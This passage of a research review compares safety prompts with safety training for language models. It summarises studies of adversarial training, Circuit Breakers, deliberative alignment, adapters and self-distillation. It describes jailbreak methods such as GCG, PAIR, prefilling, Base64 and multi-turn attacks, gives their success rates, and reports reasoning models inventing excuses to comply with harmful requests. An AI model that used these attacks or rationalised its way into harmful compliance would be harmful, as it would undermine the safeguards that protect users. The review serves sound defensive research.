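where y₊ is the reply people preferred, y₋ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. The developer then moves the chat model's weights from θ to θ′ to maximize

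E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( p_θ′(y | x) ‖ p_θ(y | x) )

over training prompts x and replies y that the model itself generates. The second term measures how far the new model's replies have drifted from the old model's, and β sets the price of drifting. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback keeps both stages but has a language model make the comparisons, usually by applying written principles.

This kind of training scores whole replies, so it can penalize one that opens with a refusal and then complies, but it scores only replies to the prompts in its training set. How much it increases over-refusal depends on the raters. If they favor a refusal whenever a request sounds alarming, the reward model will score such refusals highly too.

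### Adversarial training

Neither method includes jailbreaks unless the developer adds them. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), who introduced the HarmBench benchmark, trained a model against attacks that changed as it learned, a method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). R2D2 generates the attacks with GCG, which searches for a string that makes the model as likely as possible to begin its response with chosen harmful text. Each search takes about 20 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, which is too long to repeat from scratch at every training step.

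R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attack strings and improves them a little at a time. In each of 500 rounds, the program picks eight strings, runs five GCG steps on each against the current model, and then updates the weights to lower

−log(1 − p_θ(t | x̃)) − log p_θ(y_safe | x̃) + L_chat

The first term makes the harmful opening less probable, the second makes a fixed refusal more probable, and L_chat is the usual loss on harmless conversations. Every 50 rounds, the program resets a fifth of the pool. The run used 20,000 GCG steps, the same number as 40 separate 500-step attacks, and took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

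After R2D2 training, GCG succeeded on 5.9% of test cases, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B. The R2D2 model also resisted every attack in the benchmark better than Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base without R2D2. The gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR. On MT-Bench, the R2D2 model scored 6.0, and Mistral's own chat model, built from the same base, scored 6.5.

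### Circuit Breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that training on outputs leaves the internal states behind harmful text intact, so an attack that gets past the refusal can still reach them. These states are *representations*, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes text. Their method, Circuit Breakers, changes the representations directly.

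The method needs a set of harmful replies and a set of examples of what the model should keep doing: ordinary conversations, XSTest prompts and, for Llama 3, refusals. A model that already refuses will not produce harmful states when it sees a harmful request, so for Llama 3 Zou and colleagues used the harmful replies without the requests.

They then freeze one copy of the model and train a small set of added weights in another. Let h_old and h_new be the two copies' representations of the same text. For harmful text x_s and ordinary text x_r, the losses are

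L_s = max(0, cos(h_old(x_s), h_new(x_s)))

L_r = ‖h_old(x_r) − h_new(x_r)‖

and at step t of T the training minimizes α(1 − t/2T) · L_s + α(t/2T) · L_r. The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. L_s therefore pushes the new representation of harmful text away from the old one until the two have nothing in common, and L_r keeps ordinary text where it was. Training starts with all the weight on L_s and ends with the two balanced. If an attack then gets the model to start a harmful reply, the disrupted states should turn the rest into nonsense or a refusal.

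Zou and colleagues compared this with standard chat models and with R2D2 on HarmBench requests. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of requests for which the attack succeeds. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply.

| | Mistral 7B, standard | Mistral 7B, R2D2 | Mistral 7B, Circuit Breakers | Llama 3 8B, standard | Llama 3 8B, Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
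| Plain requests | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Average of plain requests and nine attacks | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| Over-refusal (WildChat) | 2.0 | – | 3.4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

R2D2 mainly resists GCG, the attack used in its training. The model complied with 16.5% of plain harmful requests but only 7.8% of those with a GCG suffix, so adding the attack made it more likely to refuse. Against PAIR it did only modestly better than the standard model. How much conversation quality it lost is unclear. Zou and colleagues give Mistral's chat model 7.60 on MT-Bench, while Mazeika and colleagues gave it 6.5, so R2D2 seems to lose either 1.6 points or 0.5. Neither difference isolates the effect of R2D2's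 training, because R2D2 started from Mistral's base model and not from its chat model.

Circuit Breakers protected against attacks that were not in its training and barely lowered scores on the ability tests. But it raised the share of harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, that Llama 3 refused from 2.2% to 6.2%. If there are a hundred harmless requests for every plainly harmful one, the model refuses about 36 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops.

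Zou and colleagues got most of the benefit of Circuit Breakers with a simpler method. They trained a small classifier to recognize harmful representations and cut off any reply that triggered it. At the same over-refusal rate on Llama 3, the average attack success rate over plain requests and four attacks was 6.8% with the classifier, compared with 3.1% with Circuit Breakers and 32.6% with neither.

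The Circuit Breakers paper also includes a rare direct comparison with a safety prompt, on an open model that accepts images. When an attacker altered the pixels, Circuit Breakers cut harmful replies by 84% relative to the undefended model and by 85% relative to the same model with a safety prompt, so the prompt gave no measurable protection. The prompt also lowered a visual conversation score by 3.3%, while Circuit Breakers stayed within 0.5% of the original. The comparison covered one prompt on one model, under an attack that requires access to the model's weights.

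Circuit Breakers still depends on its training data. When Zou and colleagues trained a model on a single category of harm, it resisted attacks well in that category and less well in others. Training on narrow categories such as cybercrime carried over worst. The averages in the table also include an attack that edits the model's numerical input directly, for which Zou and colleagues report a 9.6% success rate on Llama 3. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100% with a modified version of this attack.

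### Deliberative alignment

A model with a long safety policy in its prompt may overlook the part that applies to a request. *Deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI researchers introduced in December 2024, trains a model to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before it answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe the procedure:

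1. The developer collects harmful and harmless prompts, labels each with a safety category, and writes a policy for every category.
2. A strong reasoning model receives a prompt x together with the relevant policy and writes out its reasoning c and an answer y.
3. The developer discards the policy text and uses a reward model to filter out poor examples.
4. The model in training learns to produce the reasoning and the answer from the prompt alone, by minimizing −log p_θ(c, y | x).
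5. Reinforcement learning often follows, with rewards for safe replies.

The training input leaves out the policy, so training has to encode the rules in the model's weights. This makes the method a form of prompt distillation.

In April 2026 Pathmanathan and Huang tested it against PAIR on part of AdvBench, with up to eight rounds of rewriting per request. The ASR, again per request, was 68% on Llama 3.2 1B and 18% on Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 88% and 68% on the ordinary instruction-tuned versions. The larger model improved far more, but the two also came from different families and learned from different teachers, so size may not be the reason. All four figures are multiples of 2%, which would be consistent with a test of 50 requests. In that case, Llama's drop was from 44 successes to 34.

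Training on the reasoning of smaller teacher models generally reduced ability more. Qwen 2.5 14B lost 48% to 57% of its score on tests of arithmetic and general knowledge when its teacher had 1.5 billion parameters. Those tests do not measure over-refusal. The study also used one safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, both to select training examples and to judge results, which may overstate the trained models' safety.

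The trained models responded inconsistently to the same harmful request. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each one, and for a significant fraction of the requests where a single reply had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. This inconsistency helps an attacker who can resend a request, but a defender can also use it by generating several replies and choosing the safest. Pathmanathan and Huang's method picks the reply whose internal representation is least like the base model's, on the evidence that unsafe replies stay closer to it. This cut ASR on three benchmarks by 28% to 35% in relative terms and lowered scores on the ability tests by 8% to 11%. It barely changed the PAIR results, which went from 68% to 66% for Llama and stayed at 18% for Qwen.

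### Inputs unlike the training data

In 2023, Alexander Wei and colleagues (not the group behind the safety demonstrations) offered two explanations for why safety training fails. *Competing objectives* arise because a chat model also learns to follow instructions and to continue text fluently, and a prompt can set these against refusal, for example by forbidding the phrases a refusal would contain. *Mismatched generalization* arises because ordinary training covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so a model may have learned to read an encoding or a rare language without ever seeing a refusal in it.

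Both problems persist in recent models. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models on five sets of harmful requests, two of which together included 56 jailbreak techniques. Role-play, instructions that suppress refusals, and GCG strings were among the most effective. Base64 attacks multiplied the ASR on Qwen3-Next 80B by 4.4, although its reasoning version was among the three safest models overall. Two of those attacks, which combined Base64 with other tricks, multiplied the ASR on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B by 4.1.

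Even ordinary-sounding questions can fall outside the training data. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) took harmful questions that models refused and had language models generate up to a thousand ordinary-sounding questions related to each, without asking for questions that would get past a safeguard. The attack success rate (ASR) on JailbreakBench was 82% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o wrote many of the questions without refusing, because its safety training covered answering harmful questions but evidently not composing them.

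If one success counts as breaking a behavior, as is usual on JailbreakBench, a success rate of 0.17% per question becomes 82% over a thousand independent attempts. A question that has drifted from the original may also deserve an answer. The experiment, which tested two models that are now old, shows that refusal fails on some natural questions, but not that ordinary users would often ask such questions.

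Adding the missing inputs to the training data does not always close the gap. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) studies attacks that use unfinished text, which a model tends to complete. After researchers trained a model to refuse three kinds of unfinished prompt, its attack success rate rose on most of the kinds they had left out. The training also helped more on complete prompts than on unfinished ones. The researchers suggest that the model had learned surface patterns, and that refusing abruptly conflicts with its habit, learned in pretraining, of continuing a text coherently.

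Consistency training tries to avoid this by teaching a model to ignore how a request is worded. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses the model's refusal of a direct harmful request as the training target for its reply to a jailbroken version of the same request. This works only for requests that the model already refuses when asked directly. The researchers trained on 100 HarmBench requests, each with a rewrite produced by PAIR, and tested on 100 other requests in the same format. The test therefore measures generalization to new requests but not to new kinds of jailbreak.

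### The first words of the reply

If fine-tuning mostly changes how a reply begins, an attacker who can write the beginning should succeed more often. Prefilling the reply raised the ASR on standard Llama 3 8B from 12.4% to 84.9%. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in models released up to December 2025. They wrote a short passage of cooperative reasoning for each request and placed it either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. With reasoning modes off, the stronger version of the passage raised the average ASR by 5.0 points in the user's message and by 41.4 points in the reply. For ByteDance's Seed-OSS 36B, the rate rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

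Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Safety training teaches the model to respond to harmful user messages with refusals, and everything after the marker that opens the assistant's turn counts as the model's own text. The model rarely sees training examples in which its reply has begun badly and it has to change course.

Some commercial services let users write the start of a reply, so the weakness extends beyond open models. On AdvBench, the ASRs per request were:

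| Model | Plain requests | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.77% | 83.85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.54% | 75.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (chat interface) | 1.73% | 59.62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.50% | 7.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.92% | 3.46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.19% | 0.19% |

Claude's result is the most informative because Anthropic's interface accepted prefilled replies and the model still refused nearly every request. This suggests that a developer can train a model to recover from a bad opening, although a separate safeguard could produce the same result. Grok's service had such a safeguard, which returned errors in place of replies. Li and colleagues do not list OpenAI among the companies that support prefilled replies, so GPT-5.2's score may reflect the interface more than the training.

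Circuit Breakers trains the model to resist prefilling, using losses that act on harmful text wherever it appears in the reply. On Llama 3 8B, it cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 84.9% to 3.3%. An operator can also prevent prefilling without any training if users reach the model only through an ordinary chat window.

### Refusal in reasoning models

Developers often turn a chat model into a reasoning model by training it further on worked solutions in mathematics or code. Yong and Bach (2025) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that this can undo refusal even when the new data contain nothing harmful. When given the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT without any jailbreak, chat models complied less than 5% of the time, while open reasoning models built from them complied 60% to 95% of the time. A thousand training examples were enough to cause this in one model, s1.1.

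When asked directly, the models still classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. But they often noted the danger in their reasoning and then made an excuse for complying, such as that the user might be a security tester. Yong and Bach found such excuses in 20% to 60% of the cases where the model complied, depending on the model. To test whether the excuses mattered, they took 102 examples, regenerated each sentence containing an excuse until the excuse was gone, and compared the model's internal representations. The original sentences shifted the model toward compliance and away from perceiving harm, while the replacements had almost no effect.

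Adding just 50 examples of reasoning about safety to s1.1's training data raised its refusal rate on plain harmful requests above 95% on safety benchmarks, with no loss on science and mathematics tests. In about 37% of the retrained model's safe replies, the reasoning still contained an excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway. These results show how easily later training removes and restores basic refusal, which is a lower bar than resistance to jailbreaks.

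Li and colleagues found similar damage from distillation, in which a model learns from another model's output. Under the user-message version of their attack, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 7.9% of AdvBench requests, while the Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its R1 model complied with 58.6%.

Reasoning can also strengthen refusal. Under the stronger prefilling attack, GPT-OSS-120B complied with 35.2% of AdvBench requests when it answered quickly and with none when it reasoned at length first. By reasoning, it could recover from the planted opening. Against jailbreak templates, reasoning made GPT-OSS, Seed-OSS and GLM-4.5-Air more resistant but made Pangu and several Qwen3 models less resistant, consistent with Wang and colleagues' findings for Qwen3 8B and Pangu.

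Part of the apparent harm from reasoning comes from how Li and colleagues count unsafe responses. They mark a response unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contains harmful material. On one benchmark without the planted passage, four models averaged 16.3% unsafe responses with reasoning and 9.3% without, but only 10.8% of the final answers given with reasoning were unsafe. Whether the higher figure matters depends on whether users can see the reasoning.

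Model size mattered less than training. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2024 that ASR barely changed with size within a model family but varied widely between families. Li and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from size, and in most families the larger models were somewhat easier to attack. They named GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3 as the safest families, but their measure counts only unsafe replies, not refusals of harmless requests.

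## Experiments that put prompting and training on the same model

Prompt-based defenses and training methods mostly come from separate papers that use different models, attacks and judges, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Since 2025, several groups have run both in one experiment. A clean comparison would start from one model, give it the same rules once in the prompt and once through training, and attack both versions in the same way. None of these experiments meets all of those conditions. They also start from finished chat or reasoning models, most of which already have some safety training, so they compare a safety prompt with further training rather than with trained refusal as a whole.

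### Two models with different origins

A student in a Harvard course on AI safety tested whether a system prompt can substitute for safety training. The experiment compared DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with little safety-specific training, with RealSafe-R1-8B, which had extra safety training inspired by deliberative alignment. The student wrote three system prompts: a few sentences about being helpful, honest and harmless; a list of eight principles; and thirty lines of rules. The student tested each model with every combination of these prompts and with no prompt, for a total of eight settings per model. In each setting, the model answered 200 toxic requests, 200 harmless requests that sound dangerous, and 100 knowledge questions. The student repeated this three times with fresh samples.

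With the right prompts, the model without RealSafe's extra training came within 5% of RealSafe's refusal rate on toxic requests. It also refused a tenth to a fifth as many ordinary harmless requests as RealSafe did. It refused about half of the hardest harmless requests, while RealSafe refused 98% to 100%.

The two models have different bases, one a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 and the other of Meta's Llama 3.1, which may explain some of the difference in refusals. RealSafe is also just one safety-trained model, and it refuses so many harmless requests that it is easy to beat on that measure. The refusal rates on harmless requests varied a lot between runs, and the student did no significance tests. Most importantly, the experiment included no jailbreaks. Its results suggest that a prompt can achieve much of what training does on plain harmful requests, where a model only has to recognize the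 harm and decline.

### A one-sentence reminder against fine-tuning

In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared prompting and training on the same three sizes of Qwen3. (This is a different group from the one that tested role-style and task-style prompts.) Their safety reminder is one sentence added to the system prompt, telling the model that it cannot answer questions that violate regulations. They fine-tuned one version on SafeChain, a set of safe reasoning traces from a larger model; another on STAR-1, a smaller set that applies written safety policies; and a third on STAR-1 plus harmless examples.

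The safety figures below are the percentages of safe replies to harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of ready-made jailbreaks. The over-refusal figures are percentages averaged over five sets of harmless prompts.

| | Safe, 4B | Safe, 8B | Safe, 14B | Over-refusal, 4B | Over-refusal, 8B | Over-refusal, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 27.4 | 32.5 | 40.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
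| One-sentence reminder | 46.1 | 60.3 | 71.0 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 |
| SafeChain | 40.6 | 47.6 | – | 8.2 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| STAR-1 | 76.2 | 78.1 | 83.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 18.8 |
| STAR-1 and harmless examples | 56.3 | 62.1 | 72.0 | 18.2 | 15.2 | 15.0 |

The figure is missing because the published safety scores for the 14B SafeChain model appear to be a copying error. They are identical to the 4B model's scores on all five benchmarks.

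The one-sentence reminder gave more protection than SafeChain training at both sizes with usable figures. On the two larger models, it nearly matched training on STAR-1 with harmless examples added, and led to slightly fewer refusals of harmless requests. Training on STAR-1 alone beat the reminder by 30 points on the smallest model and 13 on the largest, but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. In these experiments, then, whether training beat a prompt depended on the training data. The reminder also worked better on larger models, perhaps because they follow system prompts more reliably, although three sizes from one family are weak evidence for that.

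Wang and colleagues' own method combines prompting with training. The model can call a tool that brings rules from a safety document into its context, and training teaches it when to look them up and how to apply them. Without the training, the 8B model with the tool gave safe replies to 96.6% of harmful prompts, averaged over five benchmarks, but refused 22.7% of harmless ones. With the training, it gave safe replies to 99.0% of harmful prompts and refused 4.3% of harmless ones. The group took its harmless training requests from OR-Bench, and most of the drop in refusals came on a harder subset of OR-Bench, where the rate fell from 71.7% to 5.2%. On the other four sets of harmless prompts, the average fell from 10.5% to 4.1%. Classifiers from the same family supplied the training rewards and judged the results, which may favor the trained model.

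### Reminder, demonstration and fine-tuning against six attacks

In *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested two prompt-based defenses and safety fine-tuning on the same two chat models. One prompt was a self-reminder in Xie and colleagues' 2023 wording, which still addresses the model as ChatGPT. The other was a safety demonstration consisting of one example refusal. The fine-tuning trained the models to imitate replies written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The requests, the attacks and the judge (GPT-4o) were the same for every defense.

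AutoDAN searches for jailbreak prompts automatically, and DeepInception is a ready-made template. ReNeLLM and CodeAttack hide the request inside another task, such as completing a piece of code. GPTFuzzer uses templates from a public list, and the sixth attack is PAIR. The attack columns give the attack success rate (ASR) per request. Each of the first four attacks was tested on 120 AdvBench requests, and each of the last two on 50. The final column gives the share of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts that the model refused. All figures are percentages.

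| Model and defense | AutoDAN | ReNeLLM | DeepInception | CodeAttack | PAIR | GPTFuzzer | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 2 | 60 | 2 | 72 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Self-reminder | 1 | 6 | 1 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Demonstration | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| SDGO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 67 | 93 | 88 | 82 | 32 | 20 | 2 |
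| Self-reminder | 23 | 74 | 2 | 57 | 18 | 6 | 4 |
| Demonstration | 19 | 70 | 5 | 23 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| SDGO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

On Qwen, fine-tuning held the success rates of the first four attacks to 8% or less, while ReNeLLM succeeded on at least 70% of requests against each prompt. But the fine-tuning data included prompts made with those four attacks, and neither the reminder nor the demonstration was adapted to them. Only PAIR and GPTFuzzer were absent from that data. PAIR succeeded on 5 of 50 requests against fine-tuned Qwen, 9 with the reminder, 15 with the demonstration and 16 with no defense. Fine-tuning did best against PAIR, but its lead over the reminder was small, at four requests.

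Fine-tuned Qwen's resistance to ReNeLLM and CodeAttack carried over to new requests. On 100 requests from a different benchmark, MaliciousInstruct, each attack succeeded against it 6% of the time. With the reminder, the rates were 72% for ReNeLLM and 35% for CodeAttack.

On Llama, the single demonstration looks like a better defense than fine-tuning, but it also cut the model's accuracy from 88% to 33% on grade-school mathematics and from 70% to 36% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ding and colleagues suggest that such prompts can make a model oversensitive. Qwen's scores barely changed with the same demonstration, so a defense prompt needs to be tested on each model.

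The two models also differed in which method caused more over-refusal. With the reminder, Llama refused 26% of harmless prompts, twice the rate after fine-tuning. Qwen refused 17% after fine-tuning and 4% with the reminder. The group counted refusals by searching for phrases, including "It's important to", which also appears in helpful replies. Self-reminders tend to make models add sentences about responsibility, as Xie and colleagues had noticed with ChatGPT, so Llama's 26% may be too high.

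SDGO, the group's own method, exploits a gap between what models recognize and what they refuse. When asked to classify requests that ReNeLLM had disguised, Qwen 2.5 72B labeled all of them harmful. When asked to answer them, it withstood only 21%. The training therefore makes the model judge its own replies and uses the judgments as rewards:

| | Safe reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the request harmful | +1 | −1 |
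| Model judges the request harmless | +0.5 | −0.5 |

If the model also judges a safe reply inappropriate, for example because the reply refuses a harmless request, its reward changes sign. The model writes eight replies to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. After three rounds of 2,000 prompts, none of the four attacks in the training data succeeded on either model, and PAIR succeeded on 2 of 50 requests against Qwen.

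The result suggests why a reminder often fails on Qwen. The model already had the knowledge in its weights that the request was harmful, and it showed this when asked separately. But a reminder placed before a disguised request often didn't make the model use that knowledge while it worked on the disguising task.

### Small add-ons trained on a constitution

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) used training data that contained no jailbreaks or harmful requests, which removed the advantage that Ding and colleagues' training had. They based both a prompt and a trained defense on Claude's constitution, a document of some 29,000 words in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave.

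An *adapter* is a small set of new numbers that changes how a model works while its original weights stay as they are. Lowet and Kurzeja made theirs in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 extracted principles from the constitution, invented situations that put pressure on them, and wrote conversations and short stories in which an AI acts on the principles. After filtering, this gave about 18,000 documents with 45 million tokens.
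2. The same procedure produced a control set of similar size from an invented handbook about careful work, which has no ethical content.
3. They fitted one adapter to each set, by adjusting only the new numbers so that the model predicted the documents' next tokens better.

One version of the adapters uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices with few entries. For a model with 4 billion parameters, each of these adapters had about 213,000 numbers. They then subtracted the control adapter (K) from the constitution adapter (C):

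W + α(B_C A_C − B_K A_K)

Both adapters pick up the tone and format of synthetic documents. Subtracting one from the other is meant to cancel this and leave what is specific to the constitution. The factor α sets the strength, and a provider can change it while the model is in use.

The other version acts on the model's internal states instead of its weights. At each layer and token, it adds a learned direction v to the state h, by an amount that depends on h:

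h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · v

ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so the adapter can stay inactive on text where it isn't needed. In both versions, the adapter was trained on the base model and moved unchanged to the chat model.

The comparison included two system prompts. One was a short instruction to refuse harmful requests and help fully with safe ones, and the other was an abridged constitution of about 7,700 tokens. Lowet and Kurzeja tried 20 prompts of each kind and found no large differences, so the result probably does not depend on one poorly worded prompt.

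The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B and up to 259 harmful goals. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) per goal under each defense, calculated as the undefended rate minus the published reduction, and two measures of the defense's drawbacks. All figures are percentages, and those for the LoRA adapters are averages over three training runs.

| | No defense | Safety prompt | Constitution prompt | Constitution adapter | Constitution minus control |
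|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four static attacks, average | 34.9 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Best of 75 random variations | 76.1 | 15.6 | 31.6 | 26.3 | 13.0 |
| PAIR | 44.3 | 26.2 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 3.1 |
| Crescendo (multi-turn) | 99.2 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 88.6 | 75.3 |
| ActorAttack (multi-turn) | 95.0 | 90.1 | 91.7 | 77.0 | 58.8 |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 5.0 | 10.3 | 13.0 | 22.0 | 24.3 |
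| Coding tasks passed | 45.8 | 44.4 | 44.9 | 21.4 | 25.0 |

Lowet and Kurzeja describe the prompts and adapters as comparable against static attacks, which holds for three of the four attacks. On those three, the attack success rate averaged 5.4% with the safety prompt and 4.9% with the subtracted adapter. On the fourth, a pair of public templates known as Pliny, it was 35.5% with the safety prompt and about 1% with the subtracted adapter. Overall, the versions that act on internal states did about as well as the prompts.

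Against PAIR, which can adapt to either defense, both prompts did much worse than the subtracted adapter. The constitution adapter without subtraction did no better than the constitution in the prompt. Moving the text into the weights therefore did not help by itself in this test, and the subtracted adapter's advantage came from removing the side effects of training on synthetic documents.

These side effects can be severe. The control adapter, trained only on text about careful work, raised PAIR's success rate from 44% to about 99%. Lowet and Kurzeja tested whether the adapter had learned the opposite of refusal, in which case applying it in reverse would have restored refusal. Reversing it also weakened the model's defenses, which counts against that explanation. Yong and Bach likewise found that harmless training data weakened refusal in reasoning models.

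Prompts barely helped against the two multi-turn attacks. Averaged over both, they lowered the ASR by 2 to 4 points, while the constitution adapters lowered it by about 15 and the subtracted adapters by about 30. Even with the subtracted LoRA adapter, Crescendo succeeded on three out of four goals and ActorAttack on more than half. Crescendo could use up to 20 queries per goal, which a patient person could send by hand, so neither prompts nor adapters would keep such an attacker out for long.

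### The price of the adapters

The subtracted LoRA adapter raised the refusal rate on XSTest from 5% to 24%, about twice the rate with either prompt. On a harder set of harmless requests, it raised the undefended model's refusal rate from 76% to 84%.

Part of the adapter's protection may just be a greater readiness to refuse. In the training run that did best against multi-turn attacks, the subtracted adapter lowered the average ASR by 41 points but raised XSTest refusals by 35 points. Another run lowered the ASR by 25 points and raised refusals by only 7. This second run offers a fairer comparison with the constitution prompt than the averages do, because the prompt raised refusals by a similar amount, 8 points. The prompt lowered the multi-turn ASR by only 2 points.

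But the same run lost 19 points on coding tasks, where the prompts lost almost nothing. Averaged over the three runs, the share of coding tasks passed fell from 46% to 25%, and accuracy in calling software tools from 78% to 64%. Lowet and Kurzeja call the overall loss moderate, which seems an understatement for an operator whose users write code. The version that acts on internal states still passed 38% of coding tasks but lost about as much accuracy on tool calls. Some of the coding loss may be refusals, since adapters trained directly on the chat model often refused to attempt the tasks.

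A provider can lower α to recover some usefulness or raise it for a suspicious session. The subtracted LoRA adapters protected better against multi-turn attacks than the fixed prompts over the range of strengths tested. But the attackers in these tests had no access to the model's weights, and Lowet and Kurzeja did not compare the adapters with fine-tuning the whole model. The effects were somewhat smaller and more variable on three other model families, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, with one training run per adapter.

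### Filler text between the prompt and the attack

A system prompt gets farther from the user's latest message as a conversation grows, while an adapter acts on every token. To test whether this distance matters, Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens of *The Horse in History*, a 1908 book, between the system prompt and an attack with the Pliny templates.

The adapters protected the model at every filler length. The prompts' protection shrank as the filler grew, until the prompted model was easier to jailbreak than a model with the same filler and no safety prompt. The undefended model withstood 44.8% of attacks without filler, 52.5% with 8,192 tokens and 35.9% with the full 65,536, so the comparison at each length is with an undefended model given the same filler.

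Lowet and Kurzeja attribute the result to attention. Earlier work had found that models pay less attention to system prompts as dialogues grow longer, which would weaken a prompt but not an adapter. That explains why the benefit shrinks, but not why a safety prompt ends up doing harm.

The filler test used only one kind of attack, because long filler changed the undefended model's response to the others too much for a useful comparison. It also placed the safety prompt only at the beginning. If distance from the attack is the problem, a self-reminder after the user's message should have held up better. An operator could also repeat the reminder at each turn, which might help against Crescendo too. The paper covers neither option, so its evidence applies to one common placement of a safety prompt, not to prompting in general. Many-shot attacks also use long contexts, but they fill them with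 examples of compliance, which encourage the model to comply in addition to distancing the safety prompt from the request.

### Teaching a model to behave as if it had the prompt

In the experiments so far, the prompt and the training data contain different information. Even the abridged constitution leaves out most of what the adapters could learn from their 45 million tokens. Prompt distillation removes this difference, at least in principle, because it trains the model to match its own behavior when prompted. Any remaining difference between the trained and prompted models then comes from where the instruction is stored and how well training reproduced the prompted behavior.

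*ThinkSafe*, a method from early 2026, trains a model on a fixed set of its own answers. The model first answers harmful requests with a prompt that tells it to refuse, and a safety classifier removes the unsafe answers. The model then learns to give the remaining answers without the prompt. It also learns from its own answers to harmless requests. Because the model writes its own training data, the text stays close to its usual style, which is meant to limit the loss of reasoning ability that often follows safety training.

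Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that fixed examples still spread the training signal too evenly. The prompted and unprompted models differ mostly in the first ten or so tokens of a reply, where they either refuse or start to comply. Their method, OPSA, lets the model in training (the student) write replies without the prompt. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) reads the same replies with the prompt in front of the request. At every token, the training compares the probabilities that the two assign to each possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

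D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_v P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

This is zero when P and Q agree and grows as Q gives little probability to tokens that P favors. For each request q with prompt c, the student's weights θ change to reduce

E over y ~ p_θ(· | q) of Σ_t D_KL( p_teacher(· | c, q, y₁…y_{t−1}) ‖ p_θ(· | q, y₁…y_{t−1}) )

The main experiments average this with the divergence taken in the other direction. The teacher gets a prompt telling it to refuse when the request is harmful and a prompt telling it to help when the request is harmless. If the student begins its reply to a harmful request with a word of agreement, the teacher will usually have given a refusal higher probability at that point, so the loss is large. Tokens to which the teacher and student already assign similar probabilities add almost nothing to the loss.

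The student can learn only from a prompt that changes the teacher's behavior. Fu and colleagues therefore rank prompts before training by their *teacher flip rate*, the share of harmful requests that the model answers unsafely without the prompt and safely with it:

TFR(c) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ reply to qᵢ is unsafe and reply to (c, qᵢ) is safe ]

GPT-5.5 wrote 30 candidate prompts, and three of them were each used to train three small models. On Qwen3 0.6B, the three prompts had flip rates of 11%, 71% and 78%. On all three models, the higher a prompt's flip rate, the fewer harmful replies the model gave after training with it. With only three prompts per model, a perfect ordering on any one model would arise by chance one time in six, but perfect orderings on all three are less likely to be chance.

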